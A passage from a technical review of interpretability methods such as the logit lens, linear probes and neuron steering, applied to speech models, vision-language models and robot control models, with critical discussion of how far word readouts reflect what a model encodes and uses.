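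Even so, the spelling appears in a model based on Llama 3.2 3B. The logit lens assigned most of the probability to speech units in the first two layers, to text tokens from there to about layer 25, and to speech units again at the end.

Sternberg and colleagues then used three methods to look for individual spoken words at speech positions. They counted a word as recovered if it was among the top ten candidates in any layer, at any position the word spanned. The natural speech came from seven collections of recordings, and the synthetic speech consisted of 282 short prompts such as "The capital of France is".

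| Model and recordings | Logit lens | LatentLens | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, natural | 71.7% | 40.3% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, synthetic | 61.9% | 68.1% | 87.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, natural | 40.8% | 43.6% | 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, synthetic | 32.9% | 58.7% | 87.1% |

All three methods find the words far more often than they find random words of similar frequency, but they differ in how many they find and where they find them most easily. In the Llama model, the logit lens leads LatentLens by 31 points on natural speech and trails it on synthetic speech. In the Qwen model, LatentLens leads on both. The probe's results hardly change across these conditions. The logit lens finds about half as many words in the Qwen model as in the Llama model, while the probe finds almost no difference, so the logit lens gap reflects how closely the states line up with W_U.

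The methods disagree partly because they draw on different sets of candidate descriptions. The logit lens can return anything in the vocabulary, including speech units. The probe, trained on five million labelled speech positions, is limited to 10,000 common tokens plus the test words. This version of LatentLens is limited to the test words and some random distractors. It also averages all the contexts of a word into one reference vector, whereas Krojer and colleagues keep a separate vector for each context. Random words passed the LatentLens test 14.8 percent of the time on synthetic speech and 6.3 percent on natural speech, so the synthetic test is somewhat easier.

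Counting a word as recovered if it appears at any of its positions also makes a large difference. For the logit lens on the Llama model's synthetic speech, recovery falls from 62 to 34 percent if only the last position of each word counts, and to 9 percent if only the first does. At the first position, the model has received only the start of the word. The lens gave "why" before "white", "king" before "kingdom" and "pack" before "Pakistan", and it sometimes ended on a similar-sounding wrong word, such as "line" for "lime". When "king" appears partway through "kingdom", it reflects the sound so far rather than the concept of a king.

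As with images, how closely speech representations resemble words depends on training. Sternberg and colleagues trained their own versions of the Llama model and recovered 49 percent of the words when a third of the data was interleaved. The figure was below 4 percent without interleaving, 2 percent with interleaving but no earlier training on text, and 3 percent when interleaved data made up five sixths of the mixture. Models with more recoverable words also tended to score higher on spoken tests of factual knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.70. The researchers looked only for words, and left open what happens to the acoustic side of speech when a model works in text.

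### Reading the sound or reading the coming answer

The readouts described so far come mostly from the audio positions. Much of the research on emotion and other attributes instead applies the logit lens at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. Readouts there track the answer as it forms, and the listed words can change with the question even if the recording stays the same.

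Yang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *AudioLens*, gave three models recordings, each followed by a prompt such as "The speaker's emotion is", and applied the logit lens at the word "is". They tested gender, spoken language, emotion and the kind of animal making a sound, with 500 recordings for each. A layer's score is the share of recordings for which the correct label is the most probable one on a fixed list. They averaged the layer numbers, weighting each by how far that layer's score exceeded chance, to estimate the layer at which the model determines the attribute.

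Gender settled earliest, at about layer 24 or 25, and emotion settled latest, at about layers 29 to 31, with language and animals in between. Qwen2-Audio's final answers were right 90 percent of the time for language, 89 percent for animals, 86 percent for gender and 64 percent for emotion. Answers tended to be more accurate for attributes that settled earlier, although gender was an exception in two of the three models.

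Emotion may reach the model earlier than its late layer suggests. When Yang, Ho and colleagues stopped the word "is" from attending to the audio, scores usually dropped sharply, so the information was still at the audio positions and the model retrieved it only when it had to answer. Scores at the preceding word, "emotion", were mostly lower as well. The researchers never applied the lens at the audio positions, so we don't know whether "sad" would appear there.

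The fixed list makes the lens's task much easier. "Sad" only has to rank above "angry", "disgust", "fear" and "happy", which it could do from ten-thousandth place in the full vocabulary. An ordinary top-five list would then include none of these words.

When a model answered wrongly, the correct label's score rose in the middle layers and fell towards the end, which Yang, Ho and colleagues interpret as later layers degrading information. But they sorted the recordings by the final answer, so the correct label's last score in the wrong group has to be zero, and some decline would appear even if the labels fluctuated at random. An intervention provides better evidence. They took the state from the layer where the correct label scored highest in the wrong group and added it to the state five layers later. For DeSTA2, the weakest of the models on animals, this improved accuracy by a relative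 16.3 percent, more than using a random layer did.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, also applied the logit lens at the last position. They measured how often its top three words included the word the model went on to output. This rate approached 100 percent in the final layers, as it must with this lens. They used the result to find the layers that prepare the answer, but it does not show whether the speaker's age or mood is readable.

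Readouts also depend on the layer and the moment, most clearly in models that listen and speak at once. Chang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering*, read one such model, PersonaPlex, while a user was asking about renewable energy. The middle layers were predicting the user's next words. They decoded to "own" and "pro" after the user said "their", and to "con" and "cons" after "pros and". At the same moments, the final layers reflected the model's own output, which was often silence. When a user interrupted the model, its states took about 0.6 seconds to switch from predicting its own speech to predicting the user's. Word lists from neighbouring moments, or from different layers at the same moment, may therefore reflect different speakers' words.

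### The same sentence, calm and in distress

Suppose someone says "I'll be home by nine" once calmly and once close to tears. Suppose also that, at the position for "home", the words alone give "home" a score of 9, "house" 7, "back" 6 and "upset" 1. The distressed voice adds 2 to the score for "upset", the calm voice subtracts 2, and neither changes the other scores.

| Token | Calm | Distressed |
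|---|---|---|
| home | 9 | 9 |
| house | 7 | 7 |
| back | 6 | 6 |
| upset | −1 | 3 |

The top three words are identical and fit the transcript. A linear probe trained on calm and distressed recordings could still distinguish the two. A reader could also distinguish them by subtracting one set of scores from the other, since only the score for "upset" changes. But the subtraction requires a second recording of the same sentence, which is rarely available outside a laboratory.

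At the end of the prompt "The speaker's emotion is", the lens would instead show the answer the model is about to give. If the model bases that answer on the words, it is "neutral" for both recordings, whatever the audio positions contain.

Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, ran a closely related experiment, using probes and questions about tone of voice instead of a word readout. They used recordings of the same sentences in seven styles, including happy, sad, laughing and whispered. They averaged the model's states over the audio positions, trained a probe on three speakers and tested it on a fourth. In Qwen2-Audio, the probe identified the style 78 to 80 percent of the time in every layer of the language model, compared with 14 percent for guessing. When asked to describe the tone, the model was right 19.7 percent of the time, and it recognised 1.2 percent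 of the whispers.

Qwen2-Audio's answers followed the words rather than the speaking style. For "Monday there's gonna be haze but Tuesday look for thunderstorms", it described the tone as neutral in all seven styles. For "Go to hell!", it answered "angry" or "disgusted" in six of the seven. The scoring is crude, because it searches the answers for keywords and has none for carefully enunciated speech, but that can't explain the results for whispered speech.

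A related model, Qwen2.5-Omni, did much better. It was right 53.7 percent of the time overall and recognised 94 percent of the whispers. Koduru and colleagues attribute this to its also being trained to produce speech, which would favour keeping information about how a voice sounds. That is plausible, but the two models also have different connectors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

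Newer models can make the same mistake. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) compared frustrated and neutral wordings of requests, both read in a neutral voice. For 142 items, all six proprietary models labelled the version with frustrated wording frustrated and the other neutral. In another case, all six labelled a frustrated voice neutral because the words were neutral.

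A tone of voice that a model doesn't name can still affect its answers. On neutrally worded questions, MiMo-2.6-Flash got 36 items right only with the frustrated voice and 13 right only with the neutral one. *CBT-Audio* tested how well models judge patients' distress from therapy sessions, and its 2026 case studies show that audio improved estimates most when a patient's words and delivery diverged.

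### Whether the voice survives to the later layers

Koduru and colleagues found information about speaking style throughout the language model, even in Qwen2.5-Omni, where the probe's accuracy fell only from 81 to 74 percent. Yang, Wang and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite about the same model. They also averaged the states at the audio positions, and trained probes for age, gender and emotion. The accuracy of these probes was high in layers 0 to 6, dropped at layer 7 and eventually approached chance. The accuracy of a probe for the speaker's intention, such as switching a light on or off, rose steeply at layer 7. They propose that the model's training on content suppresses information about the voice at that layer.

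The studies measured different properties, and Yang, Wang and colleagues had only 100 recordings per category, which is few for a probe with thousands of inputs. Their fine-tuning results also suggest that information about the voice reaches the later layers. They trained the models to adapt their answers to the speaker. For example, if a child asks how to fix a broken lamp, the model should tell the child to find an adult. They scored a reply 1 if it suited the speaker, 0 if it was generic and −1 if it suited the wrong kind of speaker. Before training, Qwen2.5-Omni answered everyone as an adult and averaged 0.01 on questions where age mattered. After they trained only layers 20 to 27, it averaged 0.575. A model that couldn't tell children from adults would stay near zero, so some information about age must still have reached layer 20, where the probes had found little.

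In a second model, Kimi-Audio, training the late layers did not help, so information about the speaker's voice may be lost or inaccessible in those layers. Training layers 0 to 14 with an added classifier, which had to identify the speaker's attributes from layer 14, worked in both models. On 70 questions about topics such as knives, medicines and electrical repairs, the share of suitable replies to a child's voice rose from 7 to 97 percent in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 4 to 99 percent in Kimi-Audio.

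All the voices were synthetic, and the models may have partly learned those particular voices. In a gender test with new speakers, Kimi-Audio's share of suitable replies fell from 96.5 to 68.5 percent. Still, the original models failed on the children's questions even though "child" is an ordinary word, so they did not fail for lack of vocabulary.

### Words that stay off the list, and voices without a word

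The vocabulary has words for distress, whispering and childhood, so when a readout omits them, a better readout or different training could bring them out. *Is Text All You Need?* (Hsu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually clear example. Its connector represents each short stretch of sound as a weighted average of exactly 16 rows of the input embedding matrix, so it can only describe speech in terms of the vocabulary. The weights are almost equal, so most of the information lies in which 16 tokens the connector picks and in what order.

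Hsu and colleagues counted how often each of the 1,000 most commonly picked vocabulary entries appeared in a recording, ignoring order and weights, and trained a probe on the counts. The probe identified the speaker's emotion 63.3 percent of the time, compared with 57.6 percent for a probe on the speech encoder's averaged output and 23.7 percent for always guessing the most common emotion. Only 0.08 percent of the sets of 16 picks included a word for an emotion, and the most frequent picks were unrelated word pieces. Here the audio positions encode the emotion entirely in vocabulary entries, before the language model's first layer, but a person reading those entries would not find it.

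For the sad version of the weather forecast, Qwen2.5-Omni gave the close but wrong answer "sleepy". Koduru and colleagues suggest that it detected the low energy and slow pace of sad speech but mislabeled them. A readout at the answer position would presumably also have shown "sleepy", and a reader who took it literally would have missed the sadness.

A single word is a poor fit for qualities of sound that come in degrees. People tend to hear the invented word "bouba" as round and "kiki" as pointed, for example. In *Hearing Like Humans?*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate 536 invented words on scales from 1 to 7, and applied the logit lens to the digits at the final position. In the strongest open model, the rating formed only in the deepest layers. The digits are the model's answer, so this result doesn't rule out an earlier representation of roundness at the audio positions.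 The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with people's, well below the maximum of 0.84 that the variation among listeners allowed.

A particular voice is the hardest thing to capture in words. "A hoarse older man" fits thousands of people, and adding his accent and pace narrows the field but doesn't identify him. His name would identify the voice only to someone who already knows how he sounds. A speech system can compare voices without describing them. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026) describes the standard task as deciding whether two recordings come from the same speaker.

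A language model's states can help identify a voice even when no word describes it. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Speech Models via Text-Based LLMS* (2025) averaged a model's last-layer states over each recording and used the averages to match 180 recordings from 20 speakers. The error rate was markedly lower than with two baseline methods, but this is only modest evidence because there were so few speakers.

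*SpeakerLLM* (2026) is a model built to explain comparisons between voices. A speaker encoder usually condenses a whole recording into one vector, which is enough to match identities but can remove the pitch, brightness of tone and recording conditions that an explanation would mention. *SpeakerLLM* therefore also passes the language model a more detailed sequence of vectors. The language model can use these to describe a difference in pitch between two voices, but a listener could not identify either speaker from that description alone.

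## What word readouts recover from robot control models

Researchers can check a word decoded from a robot model against the movement of the robot's arm, since there is no caption or transcript to compare it with. If a readout labels a direction inside the model "slow", they can strengthen that direction and measure whether the arm slows down. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) ran tests of this kind in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*.

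### Naming neurons by their top words

Häon and colleagues decode the model's weights instead of its states. The feed-forward network in each layer adds a weighted sum to the residual stream:

f = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_m v_m

Each value vector v_i is fixed after training, while its activation a_i depends on the input. A value vector has the same number of dimensions as a state, so W_U can score the vocabulary against it, as the logit lens does with a state. The top tokens then name the neuron. For example, one vector in layer 15 gave "tough", "strength" and "toughness". The name describes what the neuron promotes only when its activation is positive. Activations in these models can also be negative, and the neuron then lowers the scores of those words.

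The study compared π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs tokens instead of continuous movements, with PaliGemma, the vision-language model it is based on. It sampled ten random value vectors from each of the 18 layers and counted a vector as meaningful if at least four of its top 30 tokens followed a common pattern. Some patterns were semantic, such as words for mice and keyboards, and others were superficial, such as variable names written in the same style. Both models had meaningful vectors at similar rates, although robot training rewards only action tokens.

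Requiring only four of 30 tokens to fit a pattern is a lenient criterion. The reader chooses the pattern after seeing the list, several spellings of one word seem to be enough, and the other 26 tokens can be unrelated. The sample is also small, at 180 of roughly 295,000 vectors per model. But the same criterion applied to both models, so the comparison is reasonable evidence that robot training left most of the word patterns in place.

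Häon and colleagues also state that training rewired fewer than 25 percent of the neurons for action prediction. Their closest measurement is the share of action tokens among each vector's top 100 tokens, which was at least a few percent in every layer and highest in the last. This doesn't measure how many neurons changed. Training could also change a neuron's effect on action tokens further down its list while leaving "tough" at the top, so the true share of altered neurons could be higher.

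*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) sorted the neurons of a related model, π0.5, into word categories. In the last layer of the model's vision-language backbone, it assigned 40 percent of neurons to motion verbs, 18 percent to gripper states, 18 percent to objects, 14 percent to directions and 7 percent to spatial relations. These categories cover 97 percent of the layer's neurons. That looks like another case of forced choice, and the percentages probably overstate how many neurons have a clear meaning.

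### Switching on "slow" and "fast"

To test the names, Häon and colleagues collected groups of neurons with similar top words and set their activations to a fixed value α, whatever the camera showed:

f_steered = Σ (i in the group) α v_i + Σ (all other i) a_i v_i

The first experiment used OpenVLA on ten simulated household tasks, with ten runs per task for each setting. The gripper moved 27.73 percent farther on average with the "fast" group switched on than with the "slow" group, and 148.54 percent farther in the setting with the largest difference. These figures compare the two interventions with each other, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from the "fast" group speeding the gripper up and how much from the "slow" group slowing it down.

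The effects also varied widely around the average. The standardised effect size, which divides the difference by the usual variation, ranged from −0.091 (practically no effect, and with the wrong sign) to 1.419 (a large effect). All ten comparisons were still statistically significant. With 100 runs per setting, significance would be surprising for an effect as small as −0.091, so the tests may have counted individual time steps as separate samples, although they aren't independent of one another.

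The effect also depended on the neurons' depth in the network. Switching on "up" neurons from the later half moved the gripper by 0.086 on average along the measured axis, compared with 0.007 for the earlier half and 0.098 for the whole network.

#### Tests on a physical arm

For the physical tests, the researchers fine-tuned π0-FAST on demonstrations that varied in height or speed, with instructions that did not mention these differences. The arm's two tasks were to put a toy penguin in a basket and to put a toy seal on a plate. The researchers then switched on six neurons at a time and compared the results with those from making no intervention, switching on six random neurons, and adding words such as "low" to the instruction.

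The "low" group produced the lowest paths and the "slow" group the smallest movements. The "high" and "fast" groups gave about the same results as no intervention. Häon and colleagues suggest this may be because the model's normal movement was already high and fast. Intervening on random neurons changed little, and the added words had less effect than the chosen neurons.

These controls are weaker than they look. Each task had only one random group, and each condition had ten runs. Fine-tuning had paired every height with the same instruction, "place penguin in basket", so the fine-tuning data didn't link the word "low" to a low path. In the speed test, the arm executed only the unmodified model's movements, while the researchers recorded what each modified version would have done next. Every version therefore received the same camera images, but the test doesn't show that a robot under the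 "slow" intervention would move slowly through a whole task, or finish it.

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) repeated the method on a physical robot running π0.5. According to Grant and colleagues, Jin and colleagues could not steer the model by the meaning of its feed-forward neurons. One likely reason is that a separate action expert produces π0.5's movements. When Jin and colleagues switched off single sparse-autoencoder features in the backbone, the success rate in simulation fell by less than three percentage points. Switching off high-ranking features in the action expert reduced it from 96 percent to almost zero in most cases.

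#### What the word tells us

In simulation, some groups of neurons with "fast" or "slow" at the top of their word lists affect how far the arm moves. The arm never receives these words, so the neurons must act through later layers or through their direct effect on action tokens that rank too low to appear among the top words. A word identifies a direction worth testing, but it doesn't give the size of the change, the joints involved or the conditions under which the effect holds.

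Häon and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. A group labelled "slow" can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and they found that a value vector's meaning can shift between models and tasks.

### When the readout returns an action token

Some lists contain both text and action tokens. The top five tokens for one vector in OpenVLA's "up" group were "up", an action token for the value 0.428, "Up", "oks" and "cker". This list alone does not show that the corresponding neuron moves the arm up by 0.428.

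The list doesn't justify that, because an action token gives only a number. The token's slot in the sequence determines which dimension the number applies to and, in the model that *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) describes, the time step as well. Suppose the scale from −1 to 1 covers two centimetres of vertical movement or ten degrees of rotation in each direction. Then 0.428 means 0.86 centimetres up in one slot and a turn of 4.3 degrees in another. A value vector has no slot, so the action tokens in its list have no unit.

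At a known action position, an action token is far more informative than a word. Training scores a prediction there, as it does at text positions, so the logit lens can show a movement taking shape. A researcher can restrict the probabilities to the 256 action tokens and compute the average movement

x̄ = Σ p(k) x_k

where x_k is the centre of bin k and p(k) its probability. The result is a number with a unit. At a middle layer it is only as reliable as the logit lens itself.

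The tokenizer may print an action token as its old text fragment, but the fragment doesn't indicate the movement, because fragments are assigned to bins only by vocabulary order. The rows of W_U for bins that the demonstrations rarely use may also be poorly trained, because training mostly lowers the scores of those tokens and gives few examples of when their movements are right.

π0-FAST's tokenizer describes a short stretch of motion as a mixture of slow and fast waves, then merges common groups of the resulting numbers into single tokens, so its action tokens don't stand for small ranges of movement. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026) explains that early tokens set the overall path and later ones add detail. Inserting chosen tokens for slow waves also steered the robot more successfully than inserting tokens for fast waves. A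 researcher has to decode the whole sequence to find out how a token affects the path. The readout for one vector in Häon and colleagues' "slow" group included "slow" and "slowly" alongside action tokens 1403, 1327, 1340 and 1450, but a researcher can't confirm from those numbers alone that the vector promotes slow movement.

### Movements without a vocabulary

Jin and colleagues write that the logit lens does not transfer to robot models because actions lie outside the language vocabulary. This is too strong for OpenVLA but correct for models with an action expert. In π0.5, for example, a state in the action expert has 1,024 numbers. Each row of W_U has 2,048, the same as a state in the backbone, so its inner product with a state in the expert is undefined.

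Equal sizes wouldn't solve the problem, because the expert in Grant and colleagues' set-up never ranks a list of candidates. It plans 50 steps at a time, with seven numbers per step, by starting from noise and repeatedly adjusting all 350 numbers. A researcher could train a map from the expert's states to words, but the words would come from the training labels.

Other tools can describe these states in the units of the movement. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, use an "action lens", which applies the model's own action output to intermediate states. Like the logit lens, it treats a middle layer as if it were the last, but it returns numbers. They compared the movement â under a changed instruction with the movement under the original one:

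D = |â_changed − â_original|² / d

Here d is the number of values they compare. Across four models, the movement generally changed most when a random sentence replaced the instruction, less when the instruction named another visible object, and least when it named an absent object. The measure gives the size of a change but not whether it goes in the right direction. In simulation, the models still headed for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3 percent of trials when the instruction named a different one.

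In *PAIR* (2026), a linear probe recovered the full planned movement (eight steps of seven numbers) from the states of a baseline model's action tokens. Its R² reached 0.844, but only at the last block.

Jin and colleagues describe features by what the robot is doing. They find moments when the gripper's path changes, group them into recurring events such as approach, grasp and release, and look for sparse-autoencoder features whose activity changes at those moments. In OpenVLA, switching off the best-matching features one at a time reduced the success rate from 68 to 49 percent on average, while switching off random features made no difference.

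Feature 948 in π0.5's action expert had one of the clearest effects on movement, even though it came from a random comparison group and not from the search. Multiplying its activity by 1.5 made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher on average, and all 30 trials succeeded. The researchers found this by measuring the bowl's height, with no word or event to point them to the feature.

### What an average over positions loses

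Grant and colleagues tested what a summary of a robot model's states must preserve. They studied five vision-language-action models over more than 420,000 runs, mostly in simulation. For each model, they trained some sparse autoencoders on the states at individual action positions and others on the average over all positions. They then replaced the model's states with the autoencoders' reconstructions and let the robot continue.

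| Model | Success with separate positions | Success with the average |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 81% | 3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80% | 7% |
| X-VLA | 51% | 80% |
| SmolVLA | 67% | 66% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 80% | 83% |

In π0.5, giving all 50 positions the same averaged state destroyed the robot's ability to act, even though the autoencoder's reconstructions explained more than 95 percent of the variation. That figure probably measures how well the autoencoder reconstructed the average, which it was trained to do. The positions represent successive moments in the planned movement, so averaging them removes the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

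Three of the other models worked at least about as well with the average, which suggests that their action positions carry similar states. When Grant and colleagues inserted the reconstruction but kept the part of each state that the autoencoder had missed, the collapse disappeared in OpenVLA-OFT, so the lost information was in that part. A word readout of an averaged state would have the same problem in π0.5, because even an accurate description of the average couldn't show when the gripper closes.

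Even without averaging, an accurate reconstruction can fail to control the robot. Jin and colleagues' autoencoders explained over 99 percent of the variation in OpenVLA's layers 16 and 24, yet the robot almost never completed a task when the model ran on the reconstructed states. A small error can change which action bin OpenVLA selects, and the errors accumulate as the robot moves.

#### Coordinates instead of concepts

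Another experiment by Grant and colleagues suggests that the action expert's states contain information a word would miss. They recorded π0.5's expert states during one task and inserted them while the robot faced a different scene and instruction. In 99.6 percent of 1,968 episodes, the robot's movements followed the recorded task more closely than the current one. Random vectors of the same size did not have this effect. The effect was much weaker in SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5, at 52 and 57 percent.

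In a test on a physical arm, the object was 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been during the recording. With the recorded states inserted into the model, the arm went to the old location in all 50 trials. If the states had represented "pick up the block" in a form that the model applies to its current view, the arm should have gone to the block. The states apparently contained something closer to a path through fixed points in space, which "pick up" would describe only loosely.

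### From instructions to movements

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, changed words in the instruction and traced the effect on the movement, whereas word readouts start from a state and look for a word. They tested two models with action experts, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, on 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations. They replaced words with synonyms or more general terms, reversed directions such as "left" and "right", named objects that weren't in the scene, or deleted the instruction.

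Both models reacted strongly to reversed directions and to a missing instruction, but only weakly when the instruction named an absent object. In GR00T N1.7, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym. To locate these effects, Wulff and Cangelosi estimated how much the prediction error would change if they restored the original state at each layer of the action module. For GR00T N1.7, the estimates correlated at 0.95 with the results of actually restoring the states. For π0.5, the correlation was only 0.09, and for reversed directions the estimated and actual effects had opposite signs. Restoring the states still had large effects for reversed directions, so π0.5 does react to them, but the estimates do not reliably show where or how.

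The study shows that words influence the movement, but not that the models understand them. Wulff and Cangelosi always measured error against the original demonstration. If "left" were changed to "right", a model that correctly moved right would therefore look just as wrong as one whose movement was merely disrupted by the change.

In GR00T N1.7, reversing a direction had some of the largest effects on the movement but hardly changed how the states were arranged relative to one another. The difference between "left" and "right" may therefore be a small part of the state that strongly affects how the arm moves. A readout that compares states by similarity, such as a list of nearest words, could easily miss it.

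Grant and colleagues found that how much a model needs an instruction depends on the scene. Without an instruction, π0.5's success rate fell from 91 to 32 percent on tasks with different objects, and from 93 to 6 percent on tasks with different goals in the same scene. When told not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials.

Visual information also has more influence in some layers than in others. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before Acting*, erased the image patches showing the robot arm and the object it was handling, one layer at a time, in OpenVLA, π0 and a model of their own. Erasing them in early layers made the predicted movements much worse, while erasing them in the deepest layers had little effect, as with the late image positions in Gemma 4 12B. An object name decoded from a patch in the deepest layers would describe a state that contributes little to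 the movement.

### "Slow" at 0.12 metres per second

Suppose a robot carries a thin glass across a table at 0.12 metres per second. It grips the glass with a force of 38 newtons, and the glass would break at 40. If a readout returns only "slow", it gives a rough idea of the speed but leaves out how close the grip is to breaking the glass.

"Slow" is right for a speed of 0.12 metres per second but imprecise, since it also fits 0.05. Häon and colleagues recorded their demonstrations at ten steps per second, so 0.12 metres per second is 12 millimetres per step. With bins of 0.16 millimetres, as in the earlier OpenVLA example, an action token would specify the commanded speed in that direction to within about 1.6 millimetres per second. Whether 0.12 metres per second is slow also depends on the task, since a speed that is gentle for crossing the table may be too fast for setting down the glass.

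Switching on "fast" neurons wouldn't give calibrated control of speed either. If Häon and colleagues' average difference carried over exactly from distance to speed, going from "slow" to "fast" would raise the speed from 0.12 to 0.15 metres per second. Their largest difference would raise it to 0.30, and their weakest comparison suggests almost no change. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that speed and acceleration depend on how behaviour develops over several time steps. Its method therefore keeps adjusting the neurons' activations as the robot moves, instead of fixing them at one value.

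The model's state may not contain the grip force. The model on Häon and colleagues' physical robot received two camera images and the positions of six joints and the gripper, but no force measurement. Around a rigid glass, the fingers can be in the same position at 20 newtons and at 38, and the images can look the same. If all the inputs are identical, the states are too, and neither a probe nor a longer list of words could tell the two cases apart. With a soft object, the inputs might differ because the cameras could show it being squeezed.

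For their "slow" group, Häon and colleagues searched for neurons with either "slow" or "safe" among their top words, and three of the six they chose mostly promote forms of "safe". With these inputs, the readout could still rank "safe" first whether the grip force was 20 newtons below the breaking point or 2.

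## Encoded, readable and used are different properties

A model's states can lack a piece of information altogether, as with the robot's grip force. More often the information is somewhere in the state, and studies that seem to disagree about it have tested different things. For any piece of information, such as the colour of a banana in a photograph, three terms keep the tests apart:

- It is encoded if a probe can recover it from the model's states in new cases.
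- It is readable if a word readout returns a fitting word when the banana has that colour, and not when it doesn't.
- It is used if changing it inside the model changes the output.

Anything readable is also encoded, even if a particular probe misses it, because a readout computes its words from the state. Anything the model uses is encoded too, but encoded information isn't always readable or used. A probe recovered the count almost perfectly, but the logit lens seldom showed it, so the count was encoded without being readable. Feature 948 in π0.5's action expert is used without being readable, since it affects how high the robot lifts a bowl but no word indicated this. A word can also be readable when the model doesn't act on it. After Esmaeilkhani and Latecki's extra training, the logit lens finds "cat" in the final state at the cat's ear, but the answer doesn't depend on that state.

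It is harder to establish that information is encoded but not used, because this takes both a sound probe and a sound intervention.

### A probe with controls

In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhaoning Zhang (2026) gave models pairs of images that contained the same four shapes. One shape was marked in the first image, and the model had to find its exact copy in the second, where the shapes were labelled with letters. Only a comparison with the marked shape could give the answer. For "squiggles" (random closed curves), Qwen3-VL-8B chose the right letter 41 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing.

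A readout that compared the states at the shapes' locations was right every time. But Zhang supplied those locations, which the model has to find for itself, and exact copies already match at the output of the vision encoder. The perfect score therefore reflects the pictures more than the language model. A fairer probe, which used only the state at the position where the model gives its answer, was right 64 percent of the time.

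Several controls support this gap. A model biased towards "A" can answer badly even if the right answer can be recovered from its scores for the four letters. Zhang corrected for this bias by refitting the four scores on separate examples, and the probe still beat the corrected answers by 21.3 percentage points. The probe scored at most 31.5 percent when grey replaced both images, so it depended on the pictures. On photographs, the same kind of probe beat the corrected answers by at most 2.6 points, so a probe's flexibility alone doesn't create a large gap.

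To test whether the model uses this information, Zhang removed the probe's directions from the state, or made that component two or four times as large. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points, no more than with random directions. To check whether the layer responds to edits at all, Zhang pushed the state strongly towards a letter the model had not chosen. The layer responded weakly, with the answer switching to that letter in 2.8 to 3.8 percent of the synthetic items, compared with at most 0.4 percent for random directions.

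The edits also had no effect on photographs of the same scene, where the model matched points correctly 77 percent of the time. To do so, the model must have used information about the match, but not along the directions the probe had found. An intervention tests particular directions at a particular place, so it can miss the same information when it reaches the output in another form.

### An intervention in the right place

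Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, showed ten models pictures of things in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. The models sometimes answered "yellow", but linear probes still recovered the visual attribute. The probes' AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was above 0.86 a tenth of the way through every network and above 0.99 by the middle. The probes were about equally confident whether the model went on to answer "blue" or "yellow".

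The researchers then copied states from a run on a yellow banana into a run on the blue one. Replacing only the last position, a common choice in research on text models, switched the answer from the visible colour to the usual one in 0 to 1 percent of cases. Replacing all positions at the same layer switched it in 60 to 84 percent. In most models, the image positions alone accounted for nearly all of this effect. Testing only the last position would therefore have missed that the model uses the colour encoded at that layer.

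Each of these switches turned a correct answer into a wrong one, so the experiment shows more about what the models use when they succeed than about why they fail. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues attribute the failures to competition between the image and the model's expectations. They found that the strength of the encoding didn't predict a model's success rate, while the lead of "blue" over "yellow" at the final layer did, with a rank correlation of 0.847 across seven models. But that lead is practically the answer itself, so the correlation explains little. Strengthening the visual signal in early layers is a better test, and it raised accuracy by at most 3.8 points, leaving most of the errors in place.

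### When the word is always "yes"

Genpei Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, studied wrong answers to questions about whether an object is in a picture. In three models, the logit lens at the last position ranked the right answer first at some middle layer in 68 to 91 percent of the errors. Zhang concludes that the models encode the right answer but that this signal doesn't cause their output. Both parts of this conclusion have problems.

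When a model had wrongly answered "no", the lens ranked "yes" first in the middle layers 95 to 100 percent of the time, but when the model had wrongly answered "yes", the lens ranked "no" first less than 5 percent of the time. A readout that returned "yes" for every picture would score 100 and 0 percent on these two kinds of error, so the middle layers may favour "yes" whatever the picture shows. If so, the right answer isn't readable there.

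Another of Zhang's experiments fits this explanation. Adding a middle layer's scores to LLaVA-1.5-7B's final scores corrected 122 of the 142 wrong "no" answers where "yes" had ranked first in the middle layers, and 6 of the 7 where it hadn't. It corrected none of the 51 wrong "yes" answers. A constant bias towards "yes" would also correct wrong "no" answers and leave wrong "yes" answers unchanged.

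The evidence that the signal has no effect comes from inserting states from other examples, which corrected at most one answer in 50 at any layer and position. However, each inserted state came from an example with the opposite right answer, so the test could hardly have detected an effect. Suppose the model wrongly answers "no" about a dog that is in the picture. The inserted state then comes from an example where "no" was correct, so if it carries an answer, it pushes the model towards the "no" it was already giving. The test also replaced the state at only one position at a time, which had almost no effect in the banana experiment either.

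One attention head in InternVL3-8B was an exception. Swapping its output corrected 32 percent of the wrong answers in one sample, compared with 14 percent for random noise of the same size. Neither "yes" nor "no" was among the top five words for the head's output in any of 50 cases. The output may therefore be another representation that is used but not readable, although the difference from noise is borderline significant.

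### The lamp that wasn't there

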